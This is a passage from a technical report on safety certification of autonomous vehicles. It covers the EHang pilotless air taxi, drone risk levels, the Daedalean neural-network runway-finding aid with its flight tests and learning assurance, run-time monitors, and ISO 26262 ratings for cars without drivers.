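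The Civil Aviation Administration of China had no standard for such an aircraft, so in 2022 it issued special conditions for this one model, covering the data link and the ground control station as well as the aircraft. In October 2023 it issued a type certificate, which approved the new design to fly without a pilot on board, and it later approved production. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that in 2025 the administration granted an operating certificate for pilotless passenger flights to Hey Airlines, a joint venture in the city of Hefei. The American programme, by contrast, has applied existing rules to an old aeroplane, with a pilot on board at first.

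Staff in a ground command centre monitor the flights. The route is already in the aircraft's computers, so losing the link to the centre does not necessarily end the flight. But the aircraft then has only its own sensors and programmed responses to deal with anything unexpected, such as people on the landing pad. EHang's *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026) lists the model's certificates without giving the failure rates or assurance levels behind them, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the Chinese authority required as much as the FAA would.

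Accounts also differ on how far the service has progressed. EHang stated in August 2026 that operators were already flying the aircraft commercially. In July, Moran (2026) wrote in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* that sightseeing tickets were on sale in two Chinese cities. Yet in September an executive at EHang's Hefei branch described more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights there as groundwork for future commercial operations. The three sources may be using "commercial" differently, for example to mean a few paid sightseeing trips or a regular transport service.

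Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) puts the total at nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. This is a lot for a new kind of aircraft, but much less than needed to confirm a catastrophic failure rate. After n hours of flying without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour. If the average flight lasted ten minutes and none ended in a serious accident, the total would be about 17,000 hours, enough to show a rate below roughly one in 5,600 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour is nearly 2,000 times stricter. The case for the aircraft must therefore rest mainly on its design and how operators use it.

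Operators have used the aircraft cautiously so far. On its first passenger demonstration in Yamanashi, Japan, in November 2026, it carried one person 380 metres along a runway. Kazakhstan plans to start with demonstration and tourist flights of 5 to 30 minutes. Short flights on fixed routes limit the number of situations the aircraft can encounter, so the list of functions is easier to complete. A taxi service across a crowded city would need a much longer list.

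### Drones and the risk of the operation

For drones, regulators start from these limits on use. A small drone carries nobody, so the danger is to people below and to other aircraft. The same drone may be almost harmless over empty fields but dangerous over a crowd, so a regulator can set the required rigour according to where and how someone flies it.

The best-known method is the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The operator first rates the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. In the 2024 version, a drone up to one metre across, flying at no more than 25 metres per second, scores 3 over countryside with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in population density adds a point, so the same drone scores 5 over a suburb with up to 5,000. The operator can lower the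 score with measures such as a parachute. A second rating covers the risk of meeting crewed aircraft. The two ratings together determine an assurance level from I to VI. If the drone is unlikely to meet other aircraft, the countryside flight is assigned level II and the suburban flight level IV.

Each level corresponds to a rate at which the operator may lose control of the drone. The last column of the table uses the 3/n rule to show how many hours the operator would have to fly without losing control to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

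| Assurance level | Tolerated losses of control per flight hour | Hours needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| II | 10⁻² | 300 |
| III | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| IV | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| V | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| VI | 10⁻⁶ | 3,000,000 |

A maker with a few drones could fly 300 hours in weeks and 3,000 in months. Thirty thousand hours would require a sizeable fleet, and a new design could not reach three million. Flight hours can therefore replace much of the development assurance at the lower levels, but not at the highest. Similarly, in Europe, EASA reviews the drone's design at level IV and requires a type certificate at levels V and VI.

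American requirements also increase with risk. Under Part 107, a licensed remote pilot may fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds within sight, and the drone needs no certificate of airworthiness. To go beyond those limits, an operator asks the FAA for a waiver, which comes with conditions. FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2026-01246* (2026), for RYENT, has 31 conditions and relies on a remote pilot at a ground control station. FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2026-02350* (2026), for Manna Drone Delivery, has 34. According to AIA, companies that deliver goods by drone for payment, such as Wing and Amazon, also needed exemptions from 20 to 30 paragraphs of the operating rules.

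The FAA has issued type certificates for some delivery drones based largely on flight tests. The applicant flies the drone for an agreed number of hours across its approved conditions, and no failure may lead to a loss of control, a flight outside the permitted area or an emergency landing in an unplanned place. In 2022, the Matternet M2 became the first delivery drone certified this way.

ASTM International makes a similar distinction. For small drones in airspace separate from other traffic, safe flight hours alone may be enough. Air taxis and larger uncrewed aircraft that share airspace with others need a balance of flight testing, formal development assurance and operating limits.

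Flight hours are also evidence only for the version that flew them and the conditions it met. A software update may introduce an error that earlier flights could not have revealed, and hours over farmland show little about flying between tall buildings. The maker can discover such errors from crashes if the aircraft is a small drone over empty ground, but has to find them before an aircraft carries passengers.

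## A neural network that finds the runway

On a clear day, the pilot of a small aeroplane lands by looking at the runway. Its outline in the windscreen shows whether the aeroplane is too high, too low or off to one side, and the pilot corrects until it looks right. No aircraft system performs this task. Garmin's Autoland uses satellite navigation instead. An aircraft that had to land without a pilot or a satellite signal would need another way to find the runway, such as a camera.

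*How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that Acubed, an Airbus research group, gave up on hand-written rules for recognising runways in images because such rules fail too easily outside controlled surroundings. The group instead trained a neural network, which is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the calculation gives roughly the right answers for a large set of labelled examples.

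The best-documented attempt to fit such a network into aviation certification involves Daedalean, a start-up in Zurich. EASA and the company published joint studies in 2020 and 2021. Daedalean then worked with the FAA for a year on a landing aid for small aeroplanes. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the aid's design, flight tests and safety analysis. The company was assessing its own product, although FAA staff watched the tests from on board.

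### From a picture to a position

A camera under the wing takes six images a second. One neural network picks out the runways in each image, and conventional software tracks them from frame to frame. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the system crops the image to that runway, reduces it to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to another network.

This second network outputs six numbers that describe the shape of the runway in the image. They include the angle between its left and right edges, the position of the vanishing point where those edges would meet, and the distance in the image from that point to the near end of the runway. Four versions of the network, trained from different random starting weights, process every image, and the system averages their outputs. Each version also estimates how large its error might be.

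The rest of the system is ordinary software. A formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and attitude. A narrow runway nearby can look the same in a single picture as a wide one farther away, so the formula also needs the runway's real width, which comes from a database. A filter smooths the results, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is above, below or beside the correct path.

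The system works only in daylight, with at least 4 km of visibility, on hard runways with clear markings. It guides the aeroplane from about 3.7 km to about 560 m before the runway, after which a pilot or another system has to complete the landing.

### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried the prototype on two flights from Melbourne, Florida, with 18 approaches and a landing at the end of each flight. Daedalean had collected training images at some of the runways but not at Vero Beach. The network's weights did not change in flight, so the system could not get better at a runway by returning to it.

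On the first approach, to a familiar runway, the system began giving guidance at 1.9 nautical miles. For most of the descent, its output stayed within 0.3° of the path recorded by GPS. GPS was accurate only to about 10 metres, so this comparison could not reveal small errors. During sharp turns the system lost track of the runway for a few seconds, because the on-board computer could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds.

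At Vero Beach the pilot flew four approaches to one of two parallel runways. The system worked on two of them. On the remaining two, the other runway came into view first, and the system never settled on the correct one. Its estimated uncertainty was very high, and it gave no guidance. During cruise between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

The second flight began shortly before sunset. The system performed well on three approaches to the other Vero Beach runway despite glare from the sun. It slightly underestimated distance and height because the runway width in the database was wrong. As the light faded, it detected a runway at Sebastian later on each approach, but always more than a nautical mile out. It did not engage on the last landing, when the light was below its stated limits. The FAA pilots noted that they could see the runway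 in evening conditions when the system did not detect it.

Balduzzi and colleagues also measured the second network's errors on stored images. The table compares the errors on images from runways in the training data with those on images from runways that Daedalean left out of training. The figures come from partway through training.

| Output | Median error, familiar / unfamiliar runways | Error exceeded in 5% of images, familiar / unfamiliar | Errors within the network's own stated margin, familiar / unfamiliar |
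|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the vanishing point | 1.6 / 16.8 pixels | 16.8 / 292.4 pixels | 73% / 23% |
| Angle between the runway edges | 0.4° / 1.7° | 1.8° / 6.6° | 78% / 22% |
| Distance to the near end, in the picture | 1.6 / 17.3 pixels | 18.3 / 312.5 pixels | 76% / 27% |

Results on the familiar images overstate the network's accuracy, because many of those images were taken a fraction of a second before or after one used in training. But when Daedalean withheld whole approaches to one familiar Florida runway from training, the median errors were still small. The network had apparently memorised some features of particular runways, and the company concluded that it needed images of more runways.

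The last column matters most for safety. The margin is one standard deviation, so about 68% of errors should fall within it if the network estimates its uncertainty correctly. On unfamiliar runways, only about a quarter of the errors in these three outputs did. The network made larger errors there and greatly underestimated them.

### What DO-178C can and cannot check

Much of DO-178C, the standard for showing that airborne software does what its requirements call for, still applies. Developers can control versions, audit their work and report to the regulator as before. The program that runs the network is conventional software. One sample requirement is that it must process an image in less than 5 milliseconds, which a programmer can implement and test in the usual way. It is harder to apply the standard to the network's weights.

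Another of Daedalean's sample requirements is that the network must output the geometry of "a runway within the image". This does not tell a programmer or a tester what a runway looks like. The number of possible 128-by-128-pixel images in ordinary colour has more than 118,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the ones that show runways. Developers can set limits on distance, angle, brightness or contrast, but an image of a river with two bridges could meet them all.

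**Traceability.** Each version of Daedalean's second network has about 2.25 million weights, none of which can be traced to a requirement as a line of code can. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from companies including Airbus and Renault, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a trained program's behaviour is determined by data rather than by written instructions. A reviewer can therefore trace requirements to the training images, but this does not show what the network learned from them.

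Testers of conventional software measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise, because untested code may contain a mistake or an unintended function. At level A, they must exercise every statement and every outcome of every decision, and show that each condition within a decision can affect its outcome. But a neural network does much the same arithmetic for every image, so a few images can exercise nearly all its code. Replacing the trained weights with random ones would not change the coverage.

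Testers can't count combinations of internal states instead of lines of code, because a network has too many intermediate values for anyone to enumerate the combinations (Valentin, 2022, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*). Valentin, who also contributed to the Daedalean study, adds that most of these values have no meaning that an engineer could check against known facts, such as the geometry of a runway.

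### Learning assurance step by step

EASA addresses these gaps with learning assurance, a set of activities that give confidence in a function trained from data. They cover the data, the training and the trained model. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up through testing. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for training, forming a W.

#### Defining where the network must work

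Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the function must work. For Daedalean, these included the aircraft's position relative to the runway, the weather, the season, the height of the sun and the surrounding terrain. Good performance on test images is little evidence of how well the function will work outside this domain.

Translating the aircraft's operating conditions into conditions for the network is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, identifies this as a remaining problem with EASA's framework, which offers little help in tracing one set of conditions to the other. For instance, "all seasons" is clear enough to a pilot, but someone still has to decide which snow, shadows and crops the images need to show.

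#### Collecting and labelling data

The images must cover the whole domain, in roughly the proportions the aircraft will encounter. Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports, along with 30,000 computer-generated ones. To check coverage, its engineers divided three measures of the aircraft's position into ten intervals each, giving 1,000 combinations. About 700 contained at least one image. Many of the empty combinations were dangerous positions that pilots avoid, such as a steep approach far to one side. The dataset also lacked runways wider than 50 metres and desert surroundings.

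Computer-generated images can fill such gaps, but the network may learn from details that real cameras do not produce. Daedalean therefore kept these images separate from real ones when measuring performance.

People then spent about 20 seconds marking the runway in each real image. A consistent mistake by these annotators would be hard to find later, because the network would learn it and the test labels would contain it too. Daedalean had its developers inspect a sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch. They were not allowed to correct labels themselves.

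#### Training

The developers choose performance measures and targets before they start, so that they cannot adjust the targets to fit the result. They divide the images into three sets. The computer uses the training set to adjust the weights, the developers use the validation set to compare candidate networks, and they keep the test set for the end.

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the process with four attempts at training the first network. In the first, errors fell steadily on the training images but rose on the validation images, a sign that the network was memorising. The developers simplified the network and varied the images more, but errors on both sets then stayed too high. Changing how quickly the computer adjusted the weights brought the errors on the two sets closer together. After further changes to the images and the adjustment rate, both errors fell in step and met the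 target.

Each time developers compare networks on the validation images, their choice of network depends a little more on those particular images. After enough comparisons, they may have found a network that suits those images by chance, so they must not have access to the test set.

#### Verifying generalisation

A network generalises if it performs well on data that its developers did not use to build it. They check this by running the chosen network on the test set. Daedalean never prepared a test set for this project, because the product was still in design and labelling would have cost too much, so it used the validation images instead. The published errors are therefore not an independent result and could not have supported certification.

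To examine how the network reached its answers, the developers also blurred the runway in some images and the background in others. Blurring the runway usually caused much larger errors, which suggests that the network relied mainly on the runway and not on, say, a nearby building. They then looked at the images with the largest errors, most of which showed a runway very far away or very close. In one image, an annotator had marked the runway wrongly and the network's answer was right.

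#### Checking the implemented model

The network installed on the aircraft can differ slightly from the one the developers trained. Engineers may have to round its weights or remove parts of it to fit the aircraft's computer, which may also do the arithmetic slightly differently from the training hardware. They therefore run the datasets again on the final hardware and check speed and memory use. Reviewers who did not do the original work then confirm that nobody used the test data for training and that the images match the requirements.

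Daedalean's prototype ran on a commercial graphics processor and on software the company had not written to DO-178C. Certifying graphics processors is a separate problem, and EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) added an appendix on whether they can satisfy the agency's hardware guidance.

### What a million test images would show

Statisticians can calculate how far a network's average error in service might differ from its average in a test. Balduzzi and colleagues use this bound:

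ε = σ × √2 × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

Here n is the number of test images, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and δ is the probability that the test images are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The function erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function from statistics. The result, ε, is the largest difference to expect between the two averages.

The calculation measures errors in units of the uncertainty the network outputs. With a million images, σ no greater than 5 and δ of about 8 in a billion, erf⁻¹(1 − δ) is about 4.07 and ε is 0.029. If the average error in the test were 0.284, the average in service would lie between 0.255 and 0.313. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label them.

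The result depends on several assumptions. The test images must come from the same mix of conditions as the images in service, and the errors must be normally distributed. Daedalean left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were biased. The million images are also hypothetical. The averages came from the much smaller validation sets, which the study calls an optimistic substitute.

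The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive frames from one approach are not. A 90-second approach produces 540 frames of the same runway in the same light. If every frame in an approach had the same error, a million images would count as only about 1,850 independent observations, and ε would rise from 0.029 to 0.67. The true ε lies somewhere between these two values. Visiting more runways would therefore reduce ε more than recording more frames at each one.

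Even a perfect estimate of the average error would not show the rare large errors, which matter most in a landing. By the 3/n rule, developers would need 30 million landings without a dangerous error to show, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur in fewer than one landing in ten million. Smoothing the output helps with isolated bad frames but not with an error that lasts for the whole approach.

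### The same error with and without a pilot

Balduzzi and colleagues assessed the landing aid's hazards twice, once with a pilot using it for advice and once with an autopilot following it in an aircraft with no pilot.

| Failure | Pilot on board | No pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance stops, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
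| Guidance is wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring of the system is lost | Major | Catastrophic |

The guidance and its monitoring both need level C with a pilot and level A without one. The lower level reflects credit for operator action, because in daylight and good visibility the pilot is supposed to look outside, notice when the guidance is wrong and land by eye.

That assumption would need testing, as the MCAS assumption did. In the study, the dangerous case is wrong guidance that seems correct to the crew, and a pilot who has followed accurate guidance on hundreds of landings may be slow to doubt it. The ratings for the pilotless aircraft are also based on the assumption that it has another way to land. If the aircraft is relying on the camera because satellite navigation has failed, it may not have one.

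### A simple monitor for a complex function

Since nobody can yet show by the usual means that such a network meets level A, designers may try to limit the harm it can do. In run-time assurance, a simpler and fully assured monitor checks a complex function and switches to a safe alternative when limits are reached. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes this arrangement. The first edition, in 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general.

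The parts need different levels of assurance. The table applies them to a pilotless aircraft that lands using the camera.

| Part | Role in the runway case | Assurance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The networks that calculate the aircraft's position | May be below level A if the other parts contain its errors |
| Monitor and its inputs | Detect guidance that would lead the aircraft off a safe path | Level A |
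| Switch | Disconnects the guidance from the autopilot | Level A |
| Safe alternative | Climbs away and lands by another method | Level A |

This works well when a simple measurement defines the danger. Suppose a neural network plans the route of a survey drone that has to stay inside a fenced area. The monitor needs only a reliable position and a map of the boundary. If the drone gets too close to the boundary, the switch hands control to a simple program that turns it back. The monitor does not need to evaluate the planned route.

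Errors are harder for a runway monitor to detect. Wrong guidance can take the aircraft on a smooth descent towards a point beside the runway, with normal speed, bank angle and rate of descent. To detect the error, the monitor needs its own information about where the runway is.

Daedalean's design includes a monitor that measures the networks' uncertainty, including how much the four versions disagree. If the combined uncertainty is high, the monitor rejects the image as unlike the training data. In a test on stored images, it accepted about 96% of the images that contained runways, and about 1.4% of the images it accepted were false detections. The study's text describes these two measures the other way round, but this reading fits how they change with the threshold. The engineers had not finished the monitor before the Florida flights and switched it off, so those flights provide no evidence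 about it.

The test also addressed false detections in images without a runway, which is a different problem from misplacing the edges of a runway that is in the picture. On unfamiliar runways, the network's errors often far exceeded its estimated uncertainty. All four versions had been trained on the same images, so they could also produce the same wrong answer. A monitor that relies on their uncertainty may miss the errors that are most important to catch.

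If the networks gave dangerously wrong guidance once in 1,000 one-hour flights, the monitor would have to catch all but one in 10,000 of those errors to meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour that ASTM's contributors use for catastrophic failures of small aeroplanes. Its misses would also have to be independent of whatever caused the networks' errors.

Satellite navigation could provide an independent check. At 3.7 km from the runway, an error of one degree puts the aircraft about 65 metres from where it should be, which a receiver accurate to 10 metres would easily reveal. At 560 metres, the same error amounts to about 10 metres, too little for the receiver to detect reliably. A more accurate receiver would help, but one reliable enough to check the landing could also guide it. The check would also fail when the satellite signal is lost or falsified, which is when Daedalean proposed using the camera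 as a backup.

A pilot can easily make the check. The display draws the detected runway edges over the camera image, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the lines match the runway, the calculated position must be right, provided the runway width in the database is correct. A machine making the same comparison would have to recognise the runway in the image, which is the task that required a neural network. A different type of sensor, such as radar or an infrared camera, might avoid some of the same errors, but its software would also have to find the runway.

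Run-time assurance still helps, because a monitor can reject guidance outside the approved area, detect large disagreements with other instruments and command a climb while there is still room. These checks reduce the number of errors that reach the autopilot, but they do not by themselves justify a lower assurance level for the networks, because the catastrophic error is among those that remain.

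### EASA's levels and the human's role

EASA classifies AI applications by how much they leave to a person. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) describes the original three levels as assistance to humans, collaboration between human and machine, and a more autonomous machine. EASA later divided each level in two. The examples in the last column do not come from EASA.

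| Level | Human's role | How a runway finder might be used |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Uses information from the system | The display shows deviations from the correct path |
| 1B | Decides with the system's support | The system also suggests abandoning an approach |
| 2A | Directs the system and can override it | The autopilot follows the guidance while the pilot watches |
| 2B | Shares decisions with the system | Pilot and system both propose changes to the approach |
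| 3A | Steps in only when needed for safety | The aircraft lands itself while someone on the ground stands by |
| 3B | Has no role during the operation | The aircraft lands itself unsupervised |

EASA has used Daedalean's landing aid as an example of level 1A. The same networks connected to the autopilot of a pilotless aircraft would be level 3. The level does not measure how good the network is or how severe its failures would be, so developers still need the hazard assessment.

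EASA's first guidance, in 2021, covered level 1, and a second edition in 2024 added level 2. Neither covers level 3, so a manufacturer can find detailed objectives for a network that advises or works with a pilot, but not for one that replaces the pilot. A manufacturer using the level 2 guidance also still faces the problem of whether a person who is mostly watching can take over in time, which the European study of reduced crews examined.

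### Rules and standards in 2026

According to Valentin's summary of EASA's 2020 roadmap, the agency expected to approve systems for human assistance and collaboration by 2025 and to see fully autonomous commercial air transport by 2035. Its guidance so far has been a concept paper, which helps manufacturers prepare an application but is not a rule.

The agency has begun to turn it into one through a rulemaking task on AI trustworthiness, RMT.0742. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, for comment until February 2026. The proposal sets out a general framework for levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a further proposal to apply it to fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management. The German Aerospace Center's *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that developers in 2026 have objectives but no regulatory guidance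 on which tools and methods to use.

Industry is writing its own standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. It is meant to do for trained models roughly what DO-178C does for software. The joint committee has more than 500 members. In 2021 it published an analysis of where existing standards fall short. It expected to finish the new standard by the end of 2022 but was still working on drafts in 2025. Until regulators recognise a finished version, each applicant has to agree on a method with the authority.

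The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates models whose weights stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The agency proposes to start with fixed models in low-risk uses. It also asks engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who build and operate it. The roadmap is a plan of work, and a manufacturer cannot show compliance by following it.

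One method under study would replace long lists of objectives with three broad claims, called Overarching Properties. The developers must show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves as defined in all foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a hypothetical system for the FAA in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The system uses three cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assumed the system needed level A assurance and considered versions with and without a human who could override it. Their earlier example had needed only level D.

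The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. Paul and colleagues call their results promising but say the method needs more work before it is robust and practical for systems with different levels of criticality and autonomy.

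## ISO 26262 applied to a car without a driver

Aircraft manufacturers decide failure by failure whether to take credit for a pilot's response. Carmakers have to rate the driver's response for every hazard, because it is one of three inputs to the calculation that determines how rigorously they must develop a system. The calculation comes from ISO 26262, which ISO first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, and which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. (Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction.)

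The calculation assumes that someone is driving. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) traces this assumption to British industry guidelines from the 1990s, when car electronics mostly controlled functions such as ignition and fuel injection. Engineers could often make a faulty function safe by switching it off, because the driver still controlled the car.

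### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers list the malfunctions a system could have and the driving situations in which each would be dangerous. They give each combination a class for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Severity is how badly people could be hurt, and exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation. Controllability is how likely the driver or others involved, such as passengers and pedestrians, are to avoid the harm. The percentages in the table come from an annex to the standard.

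| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | People who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general | No percentage given |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% |
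| 4 | – | High probability | – | – |

The standard has a table for converting the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes a rule that gives the same answer by adding the class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest level. If the sum is below 7, or any class is 0, the hazard gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough. The rule works because successive classes of exposure and controllability are very roughly ten times apart, so adding the class numbers is like multiplying probabilities.

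A malfunction can be harmless in a car park and deadly on a motorway, so engineers rate it in many situations and keep the highest resulting ASIL. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) used 26 situations for electric power steering and 201 for hydraulic brakes.

ISO 26262 takes into account that some drivers may fail, whereas the aviation rules let analysts assume that a suitable crew response always succeeds. But the evidence for a controllability class can be weak. The annex accepts a test in which all 20 drivers cope as support for C2. By the 3/n rule, such a test shows with 95% confidence only that at least 85% of drivers would cope. By the same rule, supporting C1 would take a test of about 300 drivers with no failures.

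### Losing the power steering

Electric power steering uses a motor to add to the force of the driver's hands. If the motor cuts out without warning, the steering wheel becomes heavy. The steering column still turns the front wheels, so an attentive driver can keep steering by pulling harder. Brewer and colleagues rate this failure ASIL B.

The same motor can steer for a lane-centring system, which uses cameras to find the lane markings and keep the car between them. If the motor cuts out while nobody is holding the wheel, the car may leave its lane at the next bend. Brewer and colleagues rate the unexpected loss of lane centring ASIL B if the driver is attentive and ASIL D if the driver is inattentive or absent. They do not rate the motor separately for this use, but they say that if the lane-centring system is required to keep working after a fault, so is the steering that carries out its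 commands.

Brewer and colleagues assume C3 when the driver is inattentive or absent. They do not give the other values behind these levels, but only S3 and E4 bring the sum to 10 with C3. If severity and exposure stay the same, an attentive driver must rate C1 or better (the table uses C1), because C2 would give ASIL C.

| Who can correct the steering | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
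| Attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Inattentive driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| No driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

The motor and the ways it fails are the same in every row, but the required rigour rises by two levels. By Schildbach's figures, the maximum tolerated rate of dangerous random hardware failures falls from 100 to 10 per billion hours. Engineers rerate aircraft failures for the same reason when they remove the pilot.

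Some ratings stay the same when the driver is removed. If the lane-centring system actively steers the car out of its lane, Brewer and colleagues assign ASIL D even with an attentive driver, because they do not count on the driver to control that failure.

Brewer and colleagues cite evidence for treating an inattentive driver like an absent one. In simulator experiments, drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving than they did in manual driving. One study suggests that an inattentive driver starts steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning, but others suggest that the driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road. At 108 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and 300 metres in 10. Brewer and colleagues therefore consider it prudent to assume that the driver is inattentive unless the car has a reliable way of checking,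 which would need its own safety assessment.

Without a driver, the steering also needs a different response to faults. With an attentive driver, the car can gradually reduce the motor's help, switch the motor off and light a warning. In a driverless car, switching off the only means of steering is itself a hazard, so the steering has to keep working after a first fault, at least until the car has stopped somewhere safe. Two computers can be enough for a system that may switch itself off, because any disagreement between them reveals the fault. A system that must keep working also needs a way to tell which computer is wrong, such as a third computer and a majority vote.

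Developing a single motor to ASIL D makes it less likely to fail but does not provide a backup when it does. Schildbach criticised the first edition of ISO 26262 for tacitly assuming that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function is switched off, and expected the second edition to cover systems that have to stay available.

### What the higher rating costs

Suppliers would like to sell the same component for cars with and without a driver. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, argue that ISO 26262 makes this difficult even for parts that contribute nothing to the automation. Such a part has the same functions and failure modes in an automated vehicle, but no human can intervene if it fails, so the integrity requirements become stricter. This raises development costs and makes existing components hard to reuse.

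In Schildbach's account of ISO 26262, each requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the safety goals it serves, so a stricter rating for a hazard passes down to the components involved. If several programs run on one computer, developers must bring all of them up to the highest ASIL among them, unless they can show that the programs cannot interfere with one another. This is harder to show for automated vehicles because they typically have a centralised architecture. A stricter rating for steering could therefore increase the work on unrelated software.

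Shah and Ibarra are right that the part has not changed, but the stricter rating could still be correct. An ASIL reflects what happens to people when a part fails in a particular vehicle, and a failure that drivers used to correct is more dangerous without them. Their complaint is more convincing if the automation can do what the driver did and the rating does not account for this.

According to Shah and Ibarra, an analyst under the present standard can either assume the worst case, in which nobody can control the hazard, or classify the risk by some other method and no longer conform to the standard.

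### Rating everything C3

Brewer and colleagues chose the worst case because some proposed driverless cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could do anything about a malfunction. They also could not assume that a vehicle would have another system to correct the malfunction, because no regulation required one.

This option is simple and does not depend on any claim about the automation, but it greatly increases the number of hazards that need an ASIL. Severity and exposure can combine in 12 ways, leaving out the zero classes. At C1, nine of these combinations need only quality management, with no ASIL, and none is rated above ASIL B. At C3, only three need no ASIL, while two are rated ASIL C and one is rated ASIL D.

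C3 can also overstate the danger. If the headlights fail on an unlit road, a human driver may be unable to see the next bend, but a car that navigates by lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, might stay in its lane and stop safely. The failure would still be hazardous because other road users would have trouble seeing the car, but C3 does not account for the car's ability to keep steering.

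### Giving the automation credit

Shah and Ibarra suggest updating the definition of controllability to cover situations where no human can intervene. They want one definition that works for vehicles with and without a driver and keeps the original principles, so that the change does not introduce new risks. The new definition could count the automation's response as ISO 26262 now counts the driver's.

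The standard already allows something similar. According to Brewer and colleagues, other vehicle systems may improve controllability if they are sufficiently independent of the one that fails. In their ratings, a brake malfunction that makes the car swerve gets only ASIL B, because the driver can still steer to correct it, while the same swerve gets ASIL D if the steering causes it.

The independence condition is hard to meet for the power steering motor. If the automation can steer only through that motor, it cannot correct a motor failure, however quickly it detects one. The automation therefore gets no credit, and the rating remains ASIL D.

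Suppose instead that the automation can also steer by braking the wheels on one side of the car. Brewer and colleagues list this as a possible backup, but elsewhere in the same report doubt that the brakes could provide more than minimal steering. Even if the brakes could steer the car well enough, a single fault might disable both the steering and the brake control. For example, a drop in supply voltage could stop the steering motor and the computer that controls the brakes.

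The next table shows how quickly the credit disappears as such shared faults become more common. In this example, the automation corrects every motor failure that leaves it working, and the standard's percentages for drivers are applied to the share of failures the automation corrects. The shares are invented.

| Motor failures that also disable the automation | Failures corrected | C | ASIL with S3 and E4 |
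|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | C1 | B |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | C2 | C |
| 1 in 5 | 80% | C3 | D |

To keep the motor at ASIL B, the maker would have to show that no more than one motor failure in 100 also disables the automation. It would have to trace the power supplies, wiring, sensors and computers that the two systems share, because it could not establish this rate by testing how well the automation responds to a failed motor in otherwise perfect conditions.

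Percentages of drivers are also a poor measure of software. Drivers differ, so one may cope where another fails, but cars running the same software may all respond to a given failure in the same wrong way. Adding a second program written by another team is not a dependable remedy, because independently written versions are likely to contain the same errors, as Schildbach points out.

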